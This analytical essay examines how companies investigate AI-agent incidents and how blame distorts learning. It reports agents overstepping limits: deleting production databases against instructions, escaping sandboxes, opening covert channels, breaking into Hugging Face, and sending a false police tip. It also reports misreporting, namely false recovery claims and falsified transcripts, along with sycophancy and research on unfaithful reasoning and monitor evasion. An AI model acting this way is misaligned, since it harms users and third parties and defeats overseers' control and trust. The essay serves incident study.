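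The label can also keep evidence from accumulating. If reviewers file all ten of the agents' deletions under "user error", anyone who searches the records for incidents caused by AI will find none. The company could then truthfully report that it had seen no evidence of a problem. To avoid this, it could record separately whether an agent was involved and who was at fault.

Studies of AI-written code give some reason for concern, although they don't measure destructive actions. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, cites CodeRabbit, a code-review company, which compared 470 proposed changes to open-source software and found that those written by AI had about 1.7 times as many issues as those written by people. However, CodeRabbit sells a tool for catching such issues, and most of the issues would never cause an outage.

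Outside databases can recover some of these cases. The AI Incident Database includes a report on the Kiro outage, although Amazon attributes the outage to user error. But that report exists because employees spoke to a newspaper. If the company calls an outage user error and nobody leaks it, the outage is unlikely to appear in any public count of AI incidents.

### Pressure to use the tool

Before the December outage, Amazon had been urging its engineers to use Kiro. In an internal memo in November, it recommended its own tools over those of other companies, according to Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025). Amazon also had a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Telecomlive's *Amazon wants 80% of its developers to use AI for coding*.

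Roytburg reports that Amazon also laid off about 14,000 corporate workers in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January. One Amazon engineer told Nolan that people were relying on AI so heavily that "essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether".

None of this shows that the engineer in December used Kiro because of a memo or a target, or lacked time to check what it was doing. The workers laid off in October were mostly middle managers, according to Roytburg, and one anonymous engineer can't speak for the whole company. But investigators could have asked the engineer why they used Kiro and whether they had time to supervise it. The answers would have mattered because if managers measure how often people use an agent, and nobody measures how carefully they supervise it, some people will probably use it on tasks they would otherwise have done themselves.

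A senior AWS employee told the *Financial Times* that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". If people had warned managers beforehand, the finding of "user error" would leave out a decision to ignore them. But the employee was speaking after the event, when hindsight bias makes most failures look foreseeable. To establish whether anyone gave a warning, an investigator would have to look for one written before December.

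Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* that Amazon has since changed its guidelines for software engineers to emphasise results for customers over how much AI they use. The change would reduce the pressure, although there is no evidence that the outages prompted it.

### What Amazon changed

Amazon's remedy for the December outage was better than its finding of "user error". It made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use. The rule applies whether a person or an AI agent writes the change, and it protects against future mistakes by other engineers as well as a repeat of this one. Of the "numerous safeguards" Amazon mentioned, this is the main one it has described publicly, though The Decoder also mentions staff training.

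The Decoder argues that adding these measures only afterwards "sits uneasily" with the claim of user error. Adding them does not prove that AI was to blame, because peer review is also a sensible response to a misconfigured role. But it does imply that Amazon thought its existing safeguards were inadequate, which "user error" does not convey.

The company's own guidance for customers supports the wider view. AWS's *REL12-BP02 Perform post-incident analysis* lists common bad practices in reviewing incidents, including identifying only human errors without providing training or automation to prevent them, and focusing on blame, which creates "a culture of fear". Amazon also states that it reviews incidents whether or not they affected customers, which should reduce outcome bias in what it chooses to study.

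Amazon calls its review process "Correction of Error". In Surfing Complexity's *Why I don’t like “Correction of Error”* (2025), the software engineer Lorin Hochstein objects to the name because it implies that incidents result from errors and that reviews exist to find and fix them. Elezea's *Why "Correction of Error" Gets Incidents (and Product Failures) Wrong* (2026) highlights his strongest point, that working systems are full of defects that never cause an outage. Finding a defect after an outage is therefore easy, and doesn't explain why it caused trouble that day. The December outcome suggests that the name matters less than Hochstein fears, since the process still led to a change in the system.

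In March, Amazon went further and began a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 of its most important retail systems, according to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. NDTV reports that engineers had to document each change, get two people to review it and pass automated checks. Amazon denied that junior and mid-level engineers now needed senior approval for every AI-assisted change, and the reported rules applied whether or not AI had helped.

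A general rule made sense on the reported facts, because a rule aimed only at AI would not have covered the larger of the two outages. NDTV attributes the 2 March outage partly to Amazon's AI tool Q, but traces the 5 March outage, in which Amazon lost more than 50 times as many orders, to a change that had skipped the formal approval process.

Peer review still depends on people noticing what is wrong, and hospital safety researchers rank double-checking among the weaker remedies. If two reviewers each independently miss 25% of dangerous changes, 6.25% get past both. But the second reviewer may check less carefully after seeing that a colleague has approved the change. If the second reviewer misses 75% of what the first one missed, almost 19% get through, only modestly fewer than the 25% that get past one reviewer.

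### An engineer who blamed himself

On 26 February 2026, the software engineer Alexey Grigorev lost the live database of an online course platform while using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He wrote in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, from the newsletter alexeyondata, "This incident was my fault."

Grigorev was using Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure from written instructions. It keeps a "state file" listing what already exists. He had recently changed computers and left the file on the old one, so Terraform had no record of the running platform and started to build a second copy. He noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the agent and asked it to delete only the duplicates.

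While the agent was doing this, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer. He did not notice that the agent had unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the older one, which described the live platform. The agent then proposed using Terraform's "destroy" command, which it called "cleaner and simpler" than deleting items individually. Grigorev found this logical and let it go ahead. The command deleted the database, the network, the servers and the automatic backups.

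AWS found a backup that he could not see and restored the database about 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone contained 1,943,200 rows of students' answers.

Grigorev had some reason to blame himself. Claude had advised him to keep his new website separate from the course platform, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had also never fully tested restoring his backups. But according to Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he knows Terraform well enough to teach it, so a training course would probably not have prevented the loss.

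His remedies went well beyond trying to be more careful. He put backups outside Terraform's control, set up a daily test that restores one, and moved the state file to shared storage so that it no longer depended on a single computer. He turned on deletion protection in Terraform and in AWS. He also stopped letting agents run Terraform commands, and now reviews every plan and runs the commands himself.

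Blaming a person did not stop the inquiry in this case, partly because Grigorev was the operator, the administrator and the founder of the business, so he could change nearly everything he found. An engineer at Amazon who accepted the blame for a misconfigured role could not set permissions for every agent in the company. Someone who accepts blame voluntarily also has less reason to hide details than someone who expects punishment.

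Even his account leaves questions that only Anthropic could investigate. He could not change the agent's tendency to move from a narrow deletion to a sweeping one, or how it handled an archive he had provided for comparison. Anthropic had not responded to Nolan's request for comment when her article appeared.

The OECD's public monitor recorded the event as an AI incident, although Grigorev had blamed himself. The AI-generated summary in its entry, *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (OECD, 2026), attributes the loss to overreliance and insufficient safeguards. The monitor could classify the event this way because Grigorev had published enough detail for others to see the agent's part in it.

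### The crash in Tempe

Investigators and courts can reach very different conclusions about the same event, as they did after the 2018 Uber crash. One evening in March, a test car in self-driving mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, whose job was to take over if the system failed, had been looking down at a phone.

The National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each change discarded the record of her earlier movement, so the software could not predict that she was crossing the car's path. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. The company had also disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking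 for when the car was driving itself.

The board named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It added that Uber had assessed risks inadequately, supervised its drivers poorly and done too little about their tendency to become complacent, and it traced all three to the company's safety culture. A few months before the crash, Uber had gone from two people in each test car to one. It had recordings that would have shown drivers using their phones, but managers rarely checked them.

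In 2019, a county attorney found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide in 2020. The driver pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

This is one of Elish's examples of a moral crumple zone, but the driver really was at fault. Safety drivers had one main task, and this driver was watching a phone instead of doing it. The criminal case addressed whether the driver had committed an offence and did not need to establish why the company relied on one person to stay alert for hours with nothing to do. Anyone who took the conviction as a full explanation would miss most of what the board recommended fixing.

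### Why people monitor automation poorly

Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people's attention declines when they watch for something rare for a long time. Mackworth (1948), in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, asked people to watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and respond whenever it made a double jump. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour.

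In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) applied this result to industry. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then ask a person to watch for the machine's failures, a job people do badly. The better the machine works, the less the person practises the task by hand, yet they have to take over when conditions are hardest.

People are more likely to miss things that are rare, even in short tasks. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for tools in pictures of cluttered objects. People missed about 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but about 30% when only 1% did. People who seldom find anything seem to give up searching sooner.

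In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed research on people who supervise automated systems while doing other work. They found complacency among experts as well as beginners and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

The engineer at the database company has a similar job. On the earlier figures, a dangerous change reached the engineer once in every 500 tasks, or about once in twelve evenings at forty-one approvals an evening. The figures from these experiments may not apply directly, because an engineer reading a change can slow down or run a test, unlike someone watching a dial. But someone who has approved hundreds of harmless changes in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be dangerous.

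Giving reviewers fewer and more important decisions may work better than telling them to concentrate. In *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (2026), Somarouthu, a developer on the Kiro team, describes an agent that diagnoses faults in live systems and leaves the decision to the engineer on call. The agent only reads information in 96.9% of its actions, and the team can put controls on the rest. An engineer who had to approve only the actions that could change something would review about 31 in every 1,000. Somarouthu works on the product that runs the agent, and the article does not compare this arrangement's error rate with that of others.

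## What the finding that "the AI did it" leaves out

The database company could also blame the agent, the opposite of what Amazon did. This would spare the engineer, and it would be partly right, because the agent did choose the destructive command. But the inquiry could end as early as it would have if the company had blamed the engineer. The company would ask its supplier for a better model, much as it might have sent the engineer on a course, and leave the permissions, the approval queue and the monitoring unchanged.

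### Replacing the model

On the earlier figures, a new model that chose destructive commands half as often would cut the risk from one task in 2,000 to one in 4,000. If managers trust the new model enough to give it twice as many tasks, the company can expect as many deletions a year as before, and it will have lost its most obvious reason to look at the permissions.

When a developer corrects a model, every copy of it improves, at every company that uses it, whereas retraining an operator improves only one person. If the correction works, it can be a much stronger remedy than retraining usually is. But it doesn't protect against the next model's faults, which would do just as much damage if permissions were still broad.

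Blaming "the AI" also leaves unclear which part of the system failed. Ezell and colleagues distinguish the model from its system prompt (standing instructions that a developer adds to every conversation) and its scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools). In one of their examples, an agent fails to correct a bug because the scaffolding doesn't show it all the error messages, so a better model would have the same trouble. To tell these causes apart, investigators need the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and details of its tools. Companies seldom give this information to public incident databases.

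Blaming the AI can still be a useful start. Killoran and Park propose that organisations treat such blame as a clue and sort it into three kinds. People who say they don't know how the system works may be pointing to poor explanations. Complaints such as "I couldn't change what it decided" suggest that the design has taken too much control away from people. Moral condemnation suggests that the system crossed a line its designers or deployers should have respected. Investigators can use the scheme to decide where to look next, but Killoran and Park present it in an opinion article and do not test whether it helps organisations find more causes.

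### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, whose customers create software by describing what they want. He told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it then deleted the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

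Lemkin posted parts of the conversation that followed. The agent wrote that it had "panicked" and called the deletion a catastrophic failure on its part. It also told him he could not restore the data by rolling the database back to an earlier state. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

Of the agent's two claims, only the one about recovery was testable, and Lemkin might have lost his data if he had believed it. The claim about panic didn't help anyone work out what to fix.

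When an agent is asked why it did something, it produces an answer by continuing the conversation, as it does with any other text. It may have a list of its earlier commands, but it has no record of the computation that led to them. People often write about panic after a disaster, so a model trained on human writing might well say it panicked, whatever caused the deletion. An angry question also makes an apology more likely.

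Even an accurate confession would not have explained why the agent could delete live data during a freeze on changes. Lemkin had announced the freeze in the conversation, and he later complained that the platform gave him no way to enforce it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible". He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, make backups easier to restore, and add a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. These remedies would work even if no one found out why the agent ran the command.

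### How far stated reasoning can be trusted

Researchers can test a model's explanations by introducing something that influences its answers and checking whether the explanations mention it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues added misleading features to multiple-choice questions. In some prompts, the correct answer to every worked example was option A, and in others, the user suggested a wrong answer. These features cut accuracy by up to 36 percentage points, but the models' explanations almost never mentioned them.

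Many newer models write out their reasoning, called a "chain of thought", before they answer or act. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave two such models questions with and without a hint to the answer. When a hint changed the answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time.

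An investigator should therefore conclude little from what an agent's reasoning omits. Suppose there is an even chance that a misleading web page influenced the database agent. Suppose also that the agent mentions such an influence 25% of the time when it is real, and never when it isn't. If the reasoning doesn't mention the page, the chance that it mattered is still:

(0.50 × 0.75) / (0.50 × 0.75 + 0.50) ≈ 43%

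A model can also give a false account of how it did simple arithmetic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced the internal steps by which a Claude model added 36 and 59. One set of steps estimated the size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had got 95, it instead described the method children learn at school, adding the units and carrying the one.

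Written reasoning is more informative when the task is too hard to do without it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, repeated the hint experiments with more complicated hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When a model had to work through a hint to use it, its reasoning almost always showed that it had done so. Long, complicated incidents should resemble these harder tasks more than the easy ones, so the reasoning an agent wrote before it acted is better evidence than an explanation it gives afterwards, like the one Lemkin received.

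A careless fix can destroy the evidence in an agent's reasoning log. Ezell and colleagues cite work by Baker and others in which penalising a model for reasoning about how to cheat could lead it to hide the cheating. A developer who trains an agent to stop writing alarming thoughts may remove them from the log without improving the agent's behaviour.

### OpenAI's flattering update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it too flattering and agreeable. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. Users everywhere saw the same behaviour without having given the model unusual permissions or instructions, so the model was the obvious place to look for the cause.

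OpenAI did its own investigation of the failure and published two accounts. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this signal had weakened another that kept flattery in check. Ezell and colleagues quote OpenAI's cautious explanation that changes which had each looked beneficial "may have played a part" when combined.

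The second account also covered the decision to release the update. OpenAI's automated tests had gone well, and users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery and launched anyway. OpenAI called this the wrong decision. Restoring the old model alone would have ended the flattery, but the next update would have gone through the same release process.

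OpenAI said that problems with a model's behaviour could block future releases, even when the evidence was a tester's impression rather than a number. It also planned to test for flattery and run a trial phase with volunteers. The testers had raised their doubts before the launch, so the doubts were not a product of hindsight. But testers may also have vague doubts about many updates that turn out well, and OpenAI did not say how often that happens. It also did not say who made the decision to launch or whether anyone was under pressure to do so.

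### xAI's unauthorised change

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked it about unrelated subjects. xAI attributed this to an "unauthorized modification" of Grok's system prompt. If that is right, someone had instructed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, and another model given the same instructions might have responded similarly.

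xAI said that it had investigated thoroughly, but not which records it had examined. It wrote that the change had bypassed its existing review process for prompts. It promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, to set up round-the-clock monitoring and to publish Grok's system prompts. Publication is a useful remedy because it lets outsiders check the instructions for themselves.

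The phrase "unauthorized modification" leaves out who made the change. xAI did not identify the person or their role, and it did not explain why they made the change or how one person could bypass the review. Naming an employee in public might have been unfair, but the company could have disclosed the rest without doing so.

Three months earlier, in February, users had found that a similar change instructed Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. One of xAI's co-founders blamed an employee who had made the change without approval. xAI's statement in May did not mention this. Two such changes in three months suggest that the company's weak control over the prompt was a latent condition, and an investigator would want to know what xAI had done about that weakness after February.

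### What OpenAI knew before the break-in at Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran them in sandboxes, computing environments meant to keep them off the internet and apart from each other. They got past both restrictions and used a shared software store to post messages to each other.

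OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on 26 August. Its timeline shows that staff had seen parts of the problem for weeks:

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who later handled the July outage did not learn of the message board |
| 27 June | A security alert that responders traced to ExploitGym agents using the software store as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
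| 5 July | Signs, after an outage, that somebody had gained administrator access to the store | Staff took the store offline, closed the known route and rebuilt it; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity | Staff began to stop the tests about five and a half hours later |

The July repair closed only the route that staff had found. By 8 July, the agents had reached the internet again and set up another message board. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced it.

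Responders had linked the alert on 27 June to a message board, but on 5 July the people leading the response did not know that the board existed or why it mattered. Retraining the agents would not correct this. Leveson's CAST method looks for this sort of fault, where the people in control act without information that others in the same company have.

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that "with the benefit of hindsight" the early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post OpenAI published the same day, says they "should have". Hindsight does make such signals look clearer than they were, but on 27 June staff already knew what the agents were doing and considered whether to stop the test, so it is fair to ask what they based their advice on. OpenAI has not explained this and says it is still reviewing how it responded.

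### The conditions of the test

OpenAI identified several causes in the agents themselves, including persistence and a tendency to cheat. It also described conditions that made both more likely. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and some of these may be impossible. This group made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. A task in the group was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one outside it:

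(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

OpenAI had also allowed some agents far more reasoning than its customers can buy, and agents that reasoned longer were more likely to join the message board. The company chose these settings to measure the most its models could do, which is a good reason to use them in a test but also a reason for stronger containment.

The agents were running without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. In a test after the incident, the company found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym. If this result holds up, the missing safeguards made a very large difference. But the finding is preliminary and comes from OpenAI itself, and the company's phrase "can drop over 100x" may describe the best case.

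OpenAI already had automated monitors that read models' chains of thought, but it had not turned them on for these tests. It says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That result may overstate how well the monitors would catch a different incident, because OpenAI had used what it learned from this one to make them better at recognising this kind of behaviour.

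The company said its monitoring had focused on agents that write code for its staff. It did not say who had decided to leave these tests out of that monitoring, or who approved restarting them on 7 July. Forlini (2026) noted that the company also omitted the exact prompt its researchers had given the agents, in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

### What the outside investigators could examine

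OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI by two METR employees and one from Redwood. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full chains of thought and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing services for free.

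These records showed that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, although the break-in had looked like an attempt to steal the answers to the test. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce an acceptable answer to any task. But they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it, which it did not do in OpenAI's version of the test. Locking away the answers would therefore not have removed the main motive.

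METR also provided some of the information Forlini found missing. The instructions clearly limited the agents to one specified weakness in the target software, with a warning that they would fail if they used another method. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and some recognised in their reasoning that doing so was outside their task.

The transcripts were good but imperfect evidence. In at least 96 of them, about 7%, an agent had falsified part of the record. All the cases METR found were small tests and easy to spot, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. Most transcripts were also missing a small part of the agent's activity.

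The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. These assistants often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were studying. One summarised a harmful change that an agent had submitted under an innocent description, but did not make clear that the agent was being deceptive. When the investigators asked another assistant to review the case, it suggested that the first assistant might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

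The other 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model. OpenAI had shut the model down, encrypted it and withdrawn it from research before the investigators arrived. This was a sensible precaution with a dangerous model, but it meant the investigators could not question the model or test how it behaved under other conditions, and had to rely on existing records.

OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and agreed its seven questions with METR. The questions included which models had taken part, what the agents did and why, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test had contributed. The agreement left out OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, its planned repairs and how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI could remove any non-public information before publication. METR wrote that nothing important to the conclusions had been removed beyond what the report notes.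 It also admitted that it made some editorial choices partly because it worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in.

METR's findings are therefore strong on what the agents did, but its investigators had no mandate to judge the people who ran the test. OpenAI examined its own decisions, with advice from the security firm CrowdStrike, which also assisted its lawyers. According to OpenAI's first notice about the incident (OpenAI, 2026), its board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review. Neither CrowdStrike nor the committee has the role that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had after the Uber crash. The NTSB was an outside body with its own staff, and it reported on Uber's managers as well as on the car and driver.

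OpenAI's remedies went beyond the model. It tightened the isolation of its research systems, extended its monitors, put its largest planned training run on hold, and promised clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve restarting one. After the most serious alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, the test continued after a serious alert because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. The new rule would have required responders to pause the test unless they could justify continuing.

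### Anthropic's false police tip

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Filling in a form on such a page is close to what the model had been asked to do. The finding that "the AI sent a false tip" leaves out the decision to let a model practise on randomly chosen live websites, some of which were bound to belong to people who would take its messages seriously.

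Anthropic told the police about the false tip on 7 October, 81 days after it was sent, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police had marked the tip as spam, so it seems to have done little damage, but they called the delay unacceptable. The two dates do not show how much of the delay passed before Anthropic noticed the tip. Slow detection would call for better monitoring, but if Anthropic noticed the tip early and was slow to report it, the remedy would be a rule about whom to tell and when.

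Two days later, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), an account of its inquiry into this and similar cases. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. That remedy changes the tests as well as the model, and would have prevented the false tip even if nobody had corrected Claude's behaviour.

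The accounts differ most in how they deal with management:

| Account | Who investigated | Main records | Treatment of management decisions | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on GPT-4o | OpenAI | Training changes, test results and testers' comments | Called the decision to launch wrong | Behaviour problems can block a release |
| xAI on Grok | xAI | Not stated | Said that the change bypassed review, but not how or why | Stricter review, monitoring and published prompts |
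| OpenAI on Hugging Face | OpenAI, with outside advisers | System logs, transcripts and training records | Described missed warnings, but few of the reasons behind decisions | Isolation, monitoring and rules for stopping tests |
| METR on Hugging Face | Two METR employees and one from Redwood | Transcripts, messages and conversations with staff | Outside the agreed scope | None of its own; OpenAI used its findings |
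| Anthropic on unintended actions | Anthropic | Cases from evaluations and internal use | Changed the policy on live internet access | No live internet access in internal evaluations |

OpenAI's account of GPT-4o comes closest to properly examining a management decision, because it sets out the evidence for and against the launch as well as the result. This account may have been easier to publish than a similar one of the Hugging Face incident, in which the company had harmed another business and could expect lawsuits.

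### When the model is the right place to look

Investigators can also make the opposite mistake and blame only the surroundings. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that several of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access. Android Authority's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026) reports that the company called this a containment failure and contrasted it with the OpenAI agents, which had broken out.

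On that explanation, disconnecting the environment would have been enough. Anthropic later tested the explanation by editing the transcript of one incident to include stronger signs that the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 still attacked them, while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm. In its published assessment, Anthropic called the models' actions misaligned, meaning contrary to what the models' developers intended.

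This is better evidence than asking the model to explain itself, because Anthropic changed one thing and observed what the model did. It comes from a single transcript, and Anthropic was testing its own product, though it published the transcript so others could check it. The company also found that the models had sometimes tried to stop the task, and thought similar behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use.

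Anthropic's remedies cover both the model's surroundings and its conduct. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the company searched that many transcripts for similar cases and found four models that had reached the open internet, all in tests from the same partner. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system the company built that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person.

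Another reason to examine the model is that its behaviour may have become more common during training. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind its research model, it found that agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools. Some had earned rewards by doing so, which made them more likely to do it again. A more secure test environment might contain such a model, but the model would keep the habit when it was used elsewhere.

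Even then, the inquiry leads back to how people designed the training. OpenAI had trained its agents on some tasks that they could not complete as intended, because it was hard to check every task in such a large training run. It had also trained models to work together using an official tool, and thinks this led them to invent channels of their own. OpenAI would have made neither finding if it had only deleted the model.

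According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log their agents' misbehaviour systematically and to examine the most serious cases for the motives behind it and the training that produced those motives. METR's own work at OpenAI covered the motives but not the training.

However, a single run, good or bad, is a poor guide to what a model usually does. In the same test where some agents attacked Hugging Face, others found the message board but refused to join in, and one described the activity as "clearly infrastructure hacking". This variation is one reason for investigators to rerun an agent several times from the same starting point.

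The database company can't examine how its supplier trained the agent, but it can restrict what the next version can delete. It can also send the supplier the full log, including the reasoning the agent wrote before it ran the command. The supplier may have similar logs from other customers. If the same mistake appears under different permissions and instructions, the model is the most likely common cause.

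## What blame does to reporting and to later learning

Suppose the database company disciplines the engineer. A month later, a colleague reading a new batch of changes notices one that would delete the billing records, and rejects it. Nobody else knows, so the company will learn of this near miss only if the colleague reports it. After seeing what happened to the engineer, the colleague may keep quiet.

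Reviewers who fear blame are most likely to keep quiet about near misses like this one, because nobody else knows about them. When permissions block a deletion, software can log the attempt even if nobody wants to report it.

If the company had blamed the agent instead, the colleague would have less to fear, but the managers who chose the agent might have a reason to keep quiet about further problems.

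### Better-led hospital units and their errors

The best-known study of this problem found the opposite of what its author expected. In 1996, Harvard researcher Amy Edmondson tested whether hospital units with better leadership and teamwork made fewer mistakes with drugs. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of her paper, describes how trained investigators followed eight randomly selected units in two teaching hospitals for six months. They read patients' charts daily, visited the units and collected confidential written reports. They counted errors that had harmed a patient or could have done so, and found between 2.3 and 23.7 per thousand patient days, depending on the unit.

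Edmondson also surveyed the units' nurses, doctors and pharmacists, and 159 of 289 replied. Units whose staff rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly had more detected errors. The rank correlation was .74, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rankings match exactly. Detected errors also correlated with the quality of relationships in the unit (.74) and with how well staff thought it performed (.76).

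Her explanation was that the investigators' count depended partly on how willing staff were to reveal errors:

detected errors = actual errors × share detected

Suppose one hospital unit makes 20 errors per thousand patient days and investigators hear of 20% of them, while another makes 12 and investigators hear of 75%. They will count four errors in the first unit and nine in the second, so the second will look more than twice as dangerous even though it makes 40% fewer errors. A company that ranks its teams by the number of incidents they report could make the same mistake, and would give every team a reason to report less.

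Other results from the study fit this explanation. The correlation with coaching was .79 for errors that investigators knew about only because staff volunteered them, and .31 for errors that also appeared in the charts, where staff could not easily hide them. Harmful drug reactions that involved no error were unrelated to leadership, which suggests that investigators were not simply more thorough in the friendlier units.

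A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey, visited each unit and ranked all eight by how openly staff discussed mistakes. This ranking closely matched the error rates, with one unit clearly out of place. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient described being made to feel "on trial".

But with only eight units, a correlation of .74 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to about .95, and the gap between .79 and .31 could be due to chance. The survey question closest to punishment asked whether a unit held mistakes against people. Its correlation with detected errors was only .44, and the correlation for willingness to report was .55. Neither was statistically significant. The study is therefore better evidence about leadership in general than about punishment.

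Edmondson acknowledged that she could not separate the errors staff made from the errors investigators detected. She also did not follow any unit before and after a manager punished someone, which is the comparison the database company would need.

### Does punishment cause the silence?

Later writers mostly agree with Edmondson but have added little evidence on cause and effect. In *Blame at Work*, Lupton and Sarwar (2021) cite research suggesting that fear of blame discourages people from reporting errors and near misses, and that people become defensive once an error is known. They also say there are few empirical studies of blame at work. Their own interviews with 27 employees in the United Kingdom can show how people experience blame, but not how many reports it prevents. To their knowledge, nobody had yet established that "no-blame" approaches work.

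The link between fear and silence is plausible, but these studies don't rule out other explanations. People who would report their mistakes under any manager may choose to work for open ones. Managers may also find it easier to be open in units where mistakes rarely cause serious harm.

Companies that use AI agents could test this better than Edmondson could, because logs record many near misses whether or not anyone reports them. Suppose the database company's logs show that reviewers rejected 30 dangerous changes in three months and reported 12 of them, a reporting rate of 40%. If the rate falls to 10% after the company disciplines the engineer, but stays at 40% in a similar office that heard nothing about the case, the company has good evidence that the punishment discouraged reporting. Someone would have to check which rejected changes were dangerous, since a log may not record why a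 reviewer rejected one.

Logs can't fully replace reports. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of cloud services that provide generative AI, in which people reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors detected the rest. If a company's staff stopped reporting, it could fail to learn about many of the problems its monitors miss.

### Failures that point to a few people

Blame can also limit what an organisation learns from the failures it knows about. Desai (2015), in *Learning through the Distribution of Failures within an Organization*, studied California hospitals that performed heart bypass surgery between 2003 and 2010. He predicted that hospitals would learn less when their failures were concentrated in one unit or person than when they were spread widely.

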